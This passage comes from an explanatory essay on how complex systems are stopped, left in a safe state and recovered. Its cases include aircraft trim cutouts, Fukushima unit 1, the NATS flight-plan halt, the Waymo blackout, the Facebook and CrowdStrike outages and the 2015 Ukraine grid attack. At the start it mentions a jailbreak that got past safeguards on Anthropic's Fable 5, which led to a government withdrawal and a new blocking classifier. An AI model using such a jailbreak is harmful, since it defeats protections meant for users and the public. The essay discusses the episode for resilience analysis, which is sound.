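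Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for certain "trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had more safeguards. Mythos 5 was probably easier to restore because it had a short list of known users. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

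By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Like the June withdrawal, the classifier therefore blocks some legitimate use, but it redirects individual requests to Opus 4.8, while the withdrawal affected every user of both models.

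Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who could go back to an older one lost only the newest capabilities. Those who had built their work around Fable 5 had little legal protection. A legal article on Mondaq points out that Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that becomes illegal to provide, without being liable for customers' losses. The article advises businesses to prepare to switch to another provider, conventional software or manual work.

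### The case for cutting everything

A serious disadvantage of selective overrides is that somebody has to know what has failed. A pilot whose stabiliser is moving may not know whether the cause is the autopilot, a stuck thumb switch or a faulty relay. On the MAX, the cutout switches stop it in all three cases, and the crew can look for the cause later.

The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta and had the same trouble with MCAS. They cut power with the cutout switches, tried restoring it, and cut it again when the fault returned. They finished the flight using the hand wheel. Boeing had not yet told airlines that MCAS existed, so the crew managed without being able to diagnose the fault. The hand wheel was not enough for the Ethiopian crew, whose aircraft was flying much faster.

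A rough calculation with invented numbers can show when total cut-off is worth the loss. Suppose a fault does 50 units of harm a minute. Operators can cut everything within one minute, but finding and cutting only the faulty function takes 14 minutes on average, including the occasional wrong guess. While everything is off, losing the healthy functions does 5 units of harm a minute.

| Method | Total loss if repair takes 1 hour after the cut | Total loss if repair takes 8 hours after the cut |
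|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty function and cut only that | 14 × 50 = 700 | 700 |
| Cut everything until the repair is complete | 50 + (60 × 5) = 350 | 50 + (480 × 5) = 2,450 |
| Cut everything, then restore healthy functions after diagnosis | 50 + (13 × 5) = 115 | 115 |

Cutting everything until the repair is done beats the selective method only if the repair takes less than 130 minutes. Cutting everything and then restoring the healthy functions does better in both columns. With these times, it beats the selective method whenever the fault does more harm per minute than the loss of the healthy functions. If the fault did only 1 unit of harm a minute, the selective method would be better, because it would lose 14 units while cutting and restoring would lose 66.

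The calculation assumes that the system is safe while everything is off. That is true of an escalator stopped for the 14 minutes, but not of a ventilator with a patient on it. The loss per minute may also rise with time, as Channel 5 found when its stock of subtitles began to run out.

A fire-suppression system that floods a whole room with gas doesn't have to locate the burning machine, which is a good reason to use one. But in a 2017 Uptime Institute survey cited by Ofcom, about a third of data centre operators had experienced an accidental discharge. If accidents are that common, sound-insulating cabinets or quieter nozzles may be more useful than a faster release.

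The case for cutting off Fable 5 entirely was strongest on the first evening, when officials believed they had found a serious weakness and Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users. The case weakened as engineers learned what the jailbreak could do and could compare the risk with the disruption to customers. Perez notes that the return was conditional on evidence, which current rules for stopping AI systems barely address.

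A staged return also requires separate controls for the functions that operators want to restore, which the Ethiopian crew did not have.

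## What state the system is left in after it is stopped

On flight 302, the cutout switches stopped the trim motor but left the aircraft badly out of trim. Many stops similarly end the controller's commands without removing the heat, pressure or traffic it was managing. The designer has to decide in advance how the system should come to rest and what must keep working afterwards.

### Three ways to stop a machine

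IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the power for the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine). The descriptions below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a manufacturer's summary of the European version.

| Category | What happens | Allowed for an emergency stop |
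|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | Yes |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt under power, then the actuators lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the actuators keep their power | No |

Cutting the power at once is the simplest method, and it can work even if the controller has crashed. However, a heavy grinding wheel might spin for a minute after its motor loses power, while a powered motor could brake it in seconds. A controlled stop followed by removal of power brakes the wheel with the motor, but it depends on the drive electronics working for those few seconds.

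ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an earlier edition of ISO 13850, allows an emergency stop to cut power either immediately (category 0) or after a controlled stop (category 1), with the choice based on an assessment of the machine's risks. The trade magazine Control Design puts emergency stops in category 1 in its explanation of the equivalent US standard, but a machine with little momentum gains almost nothing from a controlled stop.

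Keeping the power on suits a robot arm that pauses while a worker loads the next part, because the arm holds its position and can resume immediately. If the power stays on after an emergency stop, a stray command could move the arm while someone is freeing a trapped hand.

Cutting power to everything can also be dangerous. A magnetic chuck, for example, is an electromagnet that grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it, and the metal could fly off if the chuck lost power. ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep running during an emergency stop, and the stop must not disable any device for releasing trapped people. The standard also requires that operators be able to press the button without having to consider the consequences, so the designer has to consider them beforehand, without knowing what the emergency will be.

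### Why a reset must not restart the machine

Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop button latches mechanically when pressed, and the stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand at the same place. If several buttons have been pressed, each one must be reset. Resetting only permits a restart, and the machine stays still until an operator gives a separate start command.

Suppose a worker on a long conveyor presses the nearest stop button and climbs in to free a colleague's sleeve. A supervisor finds the button pressed, assumes somebody leaned on it, and releases it. If releasing the button restarted the belt, both workers could be hurt. With a separate start command, the belt stays still until someone starts it, and that person has another chance to check that it is clear.

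The standard has stricter rules for machines that people stop by pulling a rope, because the person who pulled it may be many metres from the reset control. The whole rope should be visible from that control. The instructions must require staff to inspect the machine along the rope's full length before resetting it, to find out why somebody pulled the rope.

### Shutting down a chemical plant in order

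Some systems need a series of steps to stop safely. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and contrasts the main example, a process plant, with an escalator, which simply stops.

For example, a pump might slowly feed a chemical into a vessel, where it gives off heat as it reacts. A stirrer mixes the contents and cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel. A safe shutdown might go as follows.

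1. Close the feed.
2. Keep the stirrer and the cooling water running until the chemical already in the vessel has reacted.
3. Release the remaining pressure through equipment that captures or burns the gas.
4. Flush out flammable vapour with nitrogen.
5. Stop the stirrer and the cooling water.

Stopping the stirrer before the feed creates a new hazard, because the chemical then collects in the vessel without mixing or reacting. Suppose, for illustration, that the vessel holds 5,000 kg of liquid at 80°C, which boils at 110°C, and that 100 kg of this is chemical that has yet to react. Each kilogram of the chemical gives off 800 kilojoules, and warming a kilogram of the liquid by one degree takes 2 kilojoules. Without any cooling, the temperature would rise by:

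(100 × 800) ÷ (5,000 × 2) = 8°C

That is harmless. But if the stirrer stops and the feed continues for ten minutes at 50 kg a minute, there are 600 kg of unreacted chemical in the vessel, and the possible rise becomes:

(600 × 800) ÷ (5,500 × 2) ≈ 44°C

This would take the liquid to 124°C, well above its boiling point. The vessel might look calm until someone restarted the stirrer, which would mix the chemical in and release most of the heat at once.

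The right order for shutting down equipment varies between plants. In a furnace that heats oil as it flows through tubes, operators shut off the fuel before the oil flow, because oil standing in a tube above a lit burner can overheat and burst the tube.

ISO 13850 permits an emergency button to start such a sequence automatically. The sequence needs a working controller and enough power to finish, but fail-safe valves reduce this dependence. If springs close the feed valve and open the cooling valve when the power fails, the most urgent steps happen without the controller. The stirrer still stops in a power cut, so it may need a battery or a diesel generator to keep running.

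### What keeps moving, heating or waiting

A designer can choose a safe state by asking what will keep moving, heating or waiting after the controller stops, and how long the system can tolerate it.

| System | What continues after the controller stops | What a safe state needs | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinding wheel | The wheel spins | A brake | Indefinitely, once the wheel is still |
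| Chemical vessel | Unreacted material gives off heat | Cooling and stirring | As long as the cooling does |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel gives off heat | Cooling | As long as the water supply does |
| Flight-plan software | Aircraft fly and change their routes | Accurate data about each flight | A few hours |
| Driverless taxi | Other traffic moves or queues behind it | A place to stop out of the way | Until the space or the battery runs out |

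A stopped system may be able to restart only for a limited time, and this limit is easily overlooked. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes driverless taxis whose batteries ran out during a holiday traffic jam. Cars that could have driven away when the road cleared then had to wait for a recovery crew.

### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

The unit 1 reactor shut down automatically when an earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Control rods ended the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat. An hour after shutdown, this heat is roughly 1% of a reactor's full power. For unit 1 that was about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour.

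Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which could remove this heat without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes inside a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity. Both condensers started automatically within minutes of the earthquake. The operators soon shut them off because the reactor was cooling faster than its limit of 55°C an hour. They then ran one condenser intermittently by opening and closing a single valve. That valve was already closed when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment at about 15:37.

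The condensers' pipes ran outside the reactor's containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in, so a broken pipe could have released radioactive steam. To prevent this, a circuit closed the valves at both ends of the loop if it detected a break. The designers had made the circuit fail-safe, so it also signalled the valves to close if it lost control power. When the flood cut that power, some valve motors still had electricity for long enough to move the valves. Investigators could not establish how far the valves inside the containment had closed.

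The operators could not see any of this because the indicator lamps had gone dark. When some battery power returned at about 18:18, the lamps showed that a valve they had left open was now shut. They reopened the valves they could control and saw a little steam outside the building, but it soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they shut the condenser off again within minutes. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, later found the tank more than half full. Managers elsewhere on the site believed for hours that the condenser was working, and the fuel began to melt that evening.

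Closing the valves was the right response to a broken pipe, but not to a flood that left the reactor with almost no other cooling. The designers had considered leaks but had not given enough weight to the heat the reactor would keep producing. Leaving the valves in their last position after a power failure would have avoided the false isolation, but would not have saved unit 1 by itself, because the operators' own valve was already closed and they had no power to open it. They also needed a way to open a valve by hand and to see its position without electricity.

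### One flight plan stops two systems

On 28 August 2023, the software that supplies flight plans to UK air traffic controllers halted because of a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the airline had filed a valid plan that included a navigation point at Devil's Lake, North Dakota, with the code DVL. A European system then added Deauville in France, which has the same code, before sending the plan to the UK. When the UK software looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, it confused the two, so the flight appeared to leave Britain before it arrived.

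The main system disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode to keep corrupt data from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and responded in the same way. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds but ran identical software, so the backup protected against hardware faults but not against a common-cause failure in the software.

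The halt achieved its immediate purpose, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which staff could update by hand, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and speeds. Staff at seven terminals could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. NATS, the company that runs the service, had to limit the number of flights, eventually to 30 an hour for the whole country. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

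| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems halt |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | Staff first contact a specialist engineer, on call at home |
| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist should come in |
| 11:00 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | Full hardware restarts begin, and staff contact a design expert |
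| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | Staff hold a call with the software's manufacturer |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last flight restrictions end |

The specialist had to travel for an hour and a half because nobody could perform a full restart remotely. The system's design also made it hard to verify the specialist's login details. The restart did not help because the equipment that forwarded flight plans removed each one from its queue only after the software had confirmed processing it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front. Whenever the two systems reconnected, the equipment sent the plan again and the software halted again.

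The delay in reaching the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, probably mattered more than the specialist's journey. The manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the first contact, and automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes after the call. If NATS had called at 09:06 and the work had taken as long, the system would have been restored at 10:54, just before the flight restrictions began. This is optimistic, because NATS engineers had already ruled out several possible causes that morning. The engineers were also working through each level of support in turn, as NATS's procedure set out, and no single person was in charge of the incident.

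The UK Civil Aviation Authority review panel argued that the software should have set the faulty plan aside and continued with the rest. NATS replied that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was corrupt or many. The manufacturer added that losing a plan could corrupt later messages that amended it. These risks are real, but a limit on the number of rejected plans would reduce them. The software could set aside an isolated failed plan for a person to examine, and halt processing only if, say, five plans failed within ten minutes. It had processed more than 15 million plans without this fault occurring, so such a limit would rarely stop it needlessly.

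NATS discovered in June 2024 that the original 2018 software would have sent the faulty plan to staff for manual processing and continued processing the others. The manufacturer had left out the check needed to do this when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS did not know that the check had existed. The regulator had not audited the rewrite because it thought the change unlikely to create a significant safety risk. The regulator was right about safety but did not consider how much traffic the system could handle after a halt.

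### Driverless taxis that wait in traffic

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog.

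Such a backlog can grow quickly because all the cars depend on the same remote staff, even though each may handle its own uncertainty sensibly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a blackout raises demand to 50, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an answer. The queue grows more slowly once many of the cars are already in it, but by then they are blocking junctions.

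In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, under which a car cannot proceed without outside help for two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving away by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at dark traffic lights. But Waymo did not report how long the stops lasted, and a car that drives away after half an hour counts the same as one that leaves after three minutes.

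*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Stationary cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the same overload that had blocked the roads delayed the people trying to clear them.

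The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its staff had recorded only some of the incidents and that it was hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service by refusing new passengers, which did not remove the cars already on the road.

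After a failure, an automated vehicle should reach a stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for the industry's main standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. His proposal is sensible, because without a minimum a company could describe any stationary car as safe, even one stopped in front of an ambulance.

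Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. Fewer requests should reduce the backlog, but the cars are also more willing to cross dark junctions without a person's confirmation, and Waymo needs to show that this does not lead to more collisions. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for a major failure, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

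A larger simultaneous stoppage involved more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the technology company Baidu in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries.

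The police blamed a system failure without explaining it, so it is unclear whether the cars stopped by design. Either way, stopping every car where it stands is dangerous on a fast road. China then suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

### Reduced service, manual operation or a simpler controller

A system can continue with a reduced service, hand its work to people, or switch to a simpler controller instead of stopping completely. Each of these options takes resources even when it isn't needed.

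| Remedy | Example | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced service | Set aside one flight plan and process the rest | Extra design and testing | The fault is wider than it looks |
| Manual operation | Type in flight plans by hand | Staff, terminals and training | People are too slow or out of practice |
| Simpler second controller | Run traffic lights on fixed timings | A second system to build and maintain | It shares a weakness with the first, or is out of date |

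Reducing service is often the least disruptive option, because most of the system still works. The flight-plan system would have needed software that could reject one message without halting. Waymo would have had to withdraw cars as soon as requests exceeded what its remote staff could answer, but it suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began. Acting sooner would have lost some fares and perhaps stranded people who needed a ride during the blackout, but fewer cars would have been waiting at junctions.

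Manual operation can handle faults that nobody foresaw, but it rarely matches the capacity of automation. NATS told the UK Civil Aviation Authority panel that replacing 80% of the software's capacity by hand during the seven busiest months would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. This would have paid for itself if it prevented all the losses from one failure like that of August 2023 every seven to nine years, but it would not have prevented them all. NATS also expected the extra typing to introduce errors that would endanger flights. The panel accepted that full manual cover was not justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

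Keeping a specialist engineer on site at all times would require 102 more staff, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. This looks like poor value as a response to the 2023 failure, since the specialist's restart did not fix it. The panel suggested such cover for the busier summer months. A rule to call the manufacturer within an hour of an unexplained double failure would probably cost much less.

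A simpler second controller can avoid repeating an error in the first if its designers write it separately. NATS uses different software in the main and backup systems for its radio and radar, where a failure could endanger aircraft directly. It had not done this for flight plans because of the cost of development, integration and safety checks, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of another country that had. Engineers would also have to update two programs whenever the rules changed. Keeping even one program correct seems difficult, since the 2021 rewrite removed a useful check without NATS noticing.

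The second controller can do less than the first. The fixed traffic-light timings in Mushkani's proposal don't depend on predicting traffic, and the electricity fallback rotates power cuts between areas but exempts clinics and lifts. Likewise, an AI system's fallback should be able to run without the AI.

People lose the skill to operate a system by hand when automation does it for them every day. Japan's government investigation found that none of the operators on duty at Fukushima's unit 1 had run the isolation condensers in actual use before, which may help explain why they misread the fading steam. NATS's second control centre, at Prestwick, had terminals for typing in data, but its staff used them only for minor edits and were not trained to enter whole flight plans.

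Hiring more people does not solve this by itself. NATS doubted that extra specialist engineers would stay expert, because its existing specialists learn by working on projects and the new ones would mostly wait for faults. Its previous major failure had been in December 2014, almost nine years earlier, so an engineer could spend a large part of a career there and see only one or two such failures. Regular periods of manual work would help maintain these skills, but they would slow the service and introduce some errors when the automation was working properly.

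## How operators get locked out of their own systems

Operators who can run a system by hand still need access to its controls. That access may depend on a password, a door lock or a cable, and some of these may in turn depend on the system that has just failed. Operators who haven't checked for these dependencies in advance tend to discover them during the emergency.

### Listing what an override needs

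In the earlier example of the unattended radio station, the manager is at home as the river rises. The manager might be able to put a warning on air either by signing in to a web page that controls the switch or by dialling a number that operates it. The station's engineer can list what each route needs and look for events that would disable both.

| What the override needs | Web page | Telephone switch | What could remove both |
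|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Mains supply at the station | Mains supply at the station | A flooded substation |
| Network | Broadband | A telephone line that runs over the same broadband | A cut cable |
| Name or address | The page's web address | A number in the manager's online address book | An internet failure at the manager's home |
| Sign-in | Company account | PIN | Nothing obvious |
| Keys | A code from an app on the manager's phone | No key, but the same phone to make the call | A lost phone |
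| Building access | Needed if the web page freezes | Needed if the switch jams | An electronic door lock without power |
| People | The manager | The manager | Illness or a holiday |

The two routes look quite different, but a single event could remove both in every row except sign-in.

Each entry also depends on other things. The company account may depend on a sign-in server at head office, which depends on a name server, a computer that translates web names into numerical addresses. The engineer has to keep tracing these dependencies until they reach something that works without the rest, such as a battery or a metal key. Sometimes the dependencies form a loop, as when staff must sign in to repair the network but can't sign in without it. Such a loop causes no trouble while everything works, so it can go unnoticed for years.

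### How much a shared weakness costs

If each of two routes is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each route's failures come from events that disable both, such as a power cut. These shared events account for 0.1% of the time, and each route fails separately for another 0.9%. The chance of finding both down is then:

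0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%

That is roughly ten times the figure for independent routes. The result depends heavily on the shared fraction, which reliability engineers call the beta factor.

| Share of each route's failures that disables both | Both routes down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
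| 50% | 0.50% | 44 hours |

Adding a third route with the same shared weakness barely helps, because the shared events would disable that route too. In the 10% case it would save about 40 minutes a year, whereas halving the shared fraction, for example by giving one route its own battery, would save more than four hours.

An operator usually turns to the second route because the first has failed. If each route fails 1% of the time, the chance that the second has failed too is 1% if the routes are independent, but about 11% if they share a tenth of their failures. The chance can be higher still in an emergency, which may itself disable both routes. A flood, for example, creates the need for a warning and can also cut the power and the telephone line.

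### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about seven hours on 4 October 2021. The outage began during routine maintenance of the company's backbone, the fibre-optic network that links its data centres. According to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity instead took down all its connections. The company had a tool that should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook said it had nothing to add.

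The loss of the backbone then triggered a second failure. Facebook's name servers are in smaller sites around the world, and each site announces to the rest of the internet how to reach its servers. If a site can't contact the data centres, it withdraws its announcement. This makes sense when one site has a broken link, because users can go to another. With the whole backbone down, every site withdrew its announcement at once. The name servers were still running, but nobody outside could find them.

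Engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had just failed, and many of their diagnostic tools relied on the name servers. Facebook also had out-of-band access, meant to work without the main network, but that was down too, and the company didn't explain why. In *FB Outage AAR I*, posted to a mailing list about network outages, Metz (2021) guessed that staff didn't have the numerical addresses of the out-of-band equipment and expected the name servers to supply them. Such a mistake would be easy to make, and a printed list of the addresses would prevent it.

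DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's Facebook-based security login. One command had therefore cut off the network, DNS, the login system and some building access.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where the company's own security made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even in person. Once the engineers had restored the backbone, they brought services back gradually, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised restarting after large failures, but never after losing the entire backbone.

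Facebook concluded that its strict security was worth the slower recovery. That seems reasonable for locks and guards, since intruders may try to get in on any day and an outage like this is rare. It is a weaker justification for the shared dependencies, because a door system can work offline without being easier for an intruder to open.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Unlike the Facebook outage, in which the computers kept running but nobody could reach them, the CrowdStrike failure stopped the computers and left networks working. CrowdStrike makes security software that many companies install on every machine, and a faulty update made Windows computers crash. Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The affected devices included many that airlines, hospitals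 and broadcasters depended on.

CrowdStrike soon issued a corrected update, but a computer that crashes during start-up may not stay on long enough to download it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* describes the manual repair as starting Windows in a restricted mode, deleting one file and restarting. This takes minutes on one computer but can take days across thousands, because someone usually has to visit each machine. Servers rented from cloud companies had no such mode. According to The CyberWire's *Understanding the CrowdStrike-induced Microsoft outage*, administrators had to shut the server down, copy its disk, attach the copy to another server and delete the file there.

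Disk encryption also hindered repairs. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, can require a recovery key before a computer can be repaired. Many companies keep these keys in Active Directory, a central database of their users and computers, and CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory 2.0* (2024) told staff who couldn't find a key to look there. If the servers running Active Directory had also crashed, the keys were on machines that themselves needed repair. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that some organisations couldn't readily get their keys because of the outage, but did not say how many.

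CrowdStrike published an experimental way to reach the restricted mode without the key. An independent researcher who tested it told TechTarget that it left the encryption intact, because starting the restricted mode doesn't require decrypting the disk. Users still had to sign in. Microsoft later updated its repair tool to work on some computers without a key, but staff needed local administrator rights, according to Windows Central's *Updated CrowdStrike recovery tool can save you from Blue Screen of Death*. A company that checked every administrator's password against the failed directory could be unable to use this tool either.

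The CrowdStrike crashes began in Australia at about 3 p.m. on a Friday, and many broadcasters lost their playout systems. Radio Today's *The IT outage which took us back to basics* describes producers hurrying home to fetch CDs. At the Sydney station 2GB, the afternoon host could take calls but had no advertisements or recordings, so he talked for nearly three hours. The youth station triple j invited local DJs in to play until midnight, according to The Music (2024). The ABC's television news channel filled four hours with little more than live cameras, Cridland (2024) wrote in *The blue screen of death*. In Britain, Sky News went off air at about 8 a.m. and returned 50 minutes later without graphics or a teleprompter, NewscastStudio reported in *Broadcasters impacted by widespread CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

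These stations still had microphones, transmitters and people who could improvise. An automated station with nobody in the building would have had only whatever backup its engineers had installed.

When the playout system at Gold 104.3 in Melbourne failed just after 3 p.m., an emergency tape started. According to Radio Today's *Outage?* (2024), sound designer Ray Peters then noticed that he could still open NexGen, the playout system the station had replaced the previous October. He occasionally used it to check audio levels, and its music database was still connected. By 5 p.m. his production studio was feeding the station with that afternoon's planned music, while two presenters loaded songs by hand. Engineers restored the main system just before 7 p.m.

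Peters recommended having at least three levels of backup and keeping old software. The station was lucky that its old system still worked when the new one didn't, because no emergency plan called for keeping it, and the person who thought of it happened to use it. Old software that nobody updates also attracts intruders, who exploited backup equipment at two American stations in 2025. A station that wants an old system as a backup should maintain it deliberately and keep it off the internet.

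Most large American radio groups had little trouble during the global IT outage of 2024. Radio World's *Broadcasters Grapple With Global IT Outage* (2024) reports that FEMA's internet alert feed stayed up, but that FEMA asked local authorities to check their connection to it and their alert-writing software. A county whose computers had crashed might have been unable to send a warning even if every station was ready to receive one.

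### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

In Ukraine, intruders deliberately blocked operators' access to the controls. They cut electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies, in attacks that began within 30 minutes of each other. The fullest account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

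The intruders had been in the companies' office networks for more than six months. They got in by emailing staff Word and Excel files that installed malicious software, and then collected passwords. They used these to enter the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required no second proof of identity. They also learned to use the control software, which was different at each company.

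On the afternoon of 23 December, intruders took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened circuit breakers at at least 27 substations. Because they used genuine accounts and the normal control screens, their commands looked like an operator's. They also attacked what staff would need to restore power.

| What staff needed | What the intruders did |
|---|---|
| Working computers | Wiped workstations and servers |
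| Remote control of the breakers | Corrupted the devices that passed commands to substations |
| Backup power | Scheduled the servers' battery units to disconnect |
| Telephone contact with customers | Flooded a call centre with thousands of calls |

The corrupted devices were beyond repair, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with new workstations. The companies switched to manual operation, and crews restored the supply within several hours. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems.

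ICS-CERT based its account on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC had samples of the malicious software and some logs, which support the main sequence of events, but they had no recordings of network traffic during the attack. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors in 2021, according to an update to CISA's copy of the alert.

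SANS and E-ISAC suggested limiting each workstation to part of the grid, such as the eastern or western breakers. This would have reduced the damage an intruder could do from each captured workstation, but it could also lock out a legitimate operator covering for a colleague, unless a supervisor can quickly extend that operator's area.

A second attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, cut power from a substation run by Ukraine's national grid company. Staff switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). This attack affected one substation and the earlier one affected dozens, so the faster response doesn't prove that Ukrainian utilities had become better prepared.

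### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Lockout can also affect a company's customers. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and blocks attacks on them. Site owners control the service through an online dashboard. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed the software that handles this traffic.

Cloudflare's dashboard mostly still worked during the company's November 2025 outage, but customers who had not already signed in were locked out from 11:30 to 13:10 UTC (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test of whether a visitor is human, which had failed. Engineers restored access by routing an internal storage service around the crashed software. A backlog of login attempts later overwhelmed the dashboard, causing a second lockout from 14:40 to 15:30.

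Site owners might have needed that dashboard to switch off the faulty filter or send visitors around Cloudflare. In Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025), a security specialist advised companies to use more than one provider for their name servers. The second provider helps only if customers can sign in to it without the first.

Two months earlier, on 12 September, the dashboard that Cloudflare's customers use to control their settings was wholly or partly unavailable for an hour, although the network still delivered stored copies of web pages (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to those pages would have noticed nothing, but the owners might have been unable to change a setting in an emergency.

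### Ways back in, and the weaknesses they add

Out-of-band access gives engineers a path to equipment that is separate from the main network. For a router, an engineer can connect a small computer with a battery and a mobile connection to the router's console port. If the main network fails, someone at home can look up the small computer's IP address on a printed list, sign in with an account stored on that computer, and type commands to the router as if standing beside it. The engineer should also ask the mobile company where its cables run, because the nearest mast may use the same fibre as the main network.

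An emergency route gives intruders another way in, and staff may not watch it closely because they rarely use it. ICS-CERT warned that modems are especially insecure and advised operators to open remote access themselves and for a limited time. An emergency route can't fully follow that advice, since the people who would open it may be the ones locked out. A company can leave the route open but accept connections only from a few known devices, with an alarm whenever anyone uses it. The same caution applies to equipment that seems too minor to attack, since the Ukrainian intruders shut down the battery units through a remote maintenance feature.

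If the sign-in server fails, a break-glass account can still let staff in. The equipment itself has to store the account's login details, or the account will fail along with the server. A manager might create a long random password, seal copies in envelopes and put them in safes at two sites. When someone opens an envelope and signs in, the equipment should sound an alarm, record what the person does and keep that record locally until the network returns. Staff then review the record, change the password and seal new copies.

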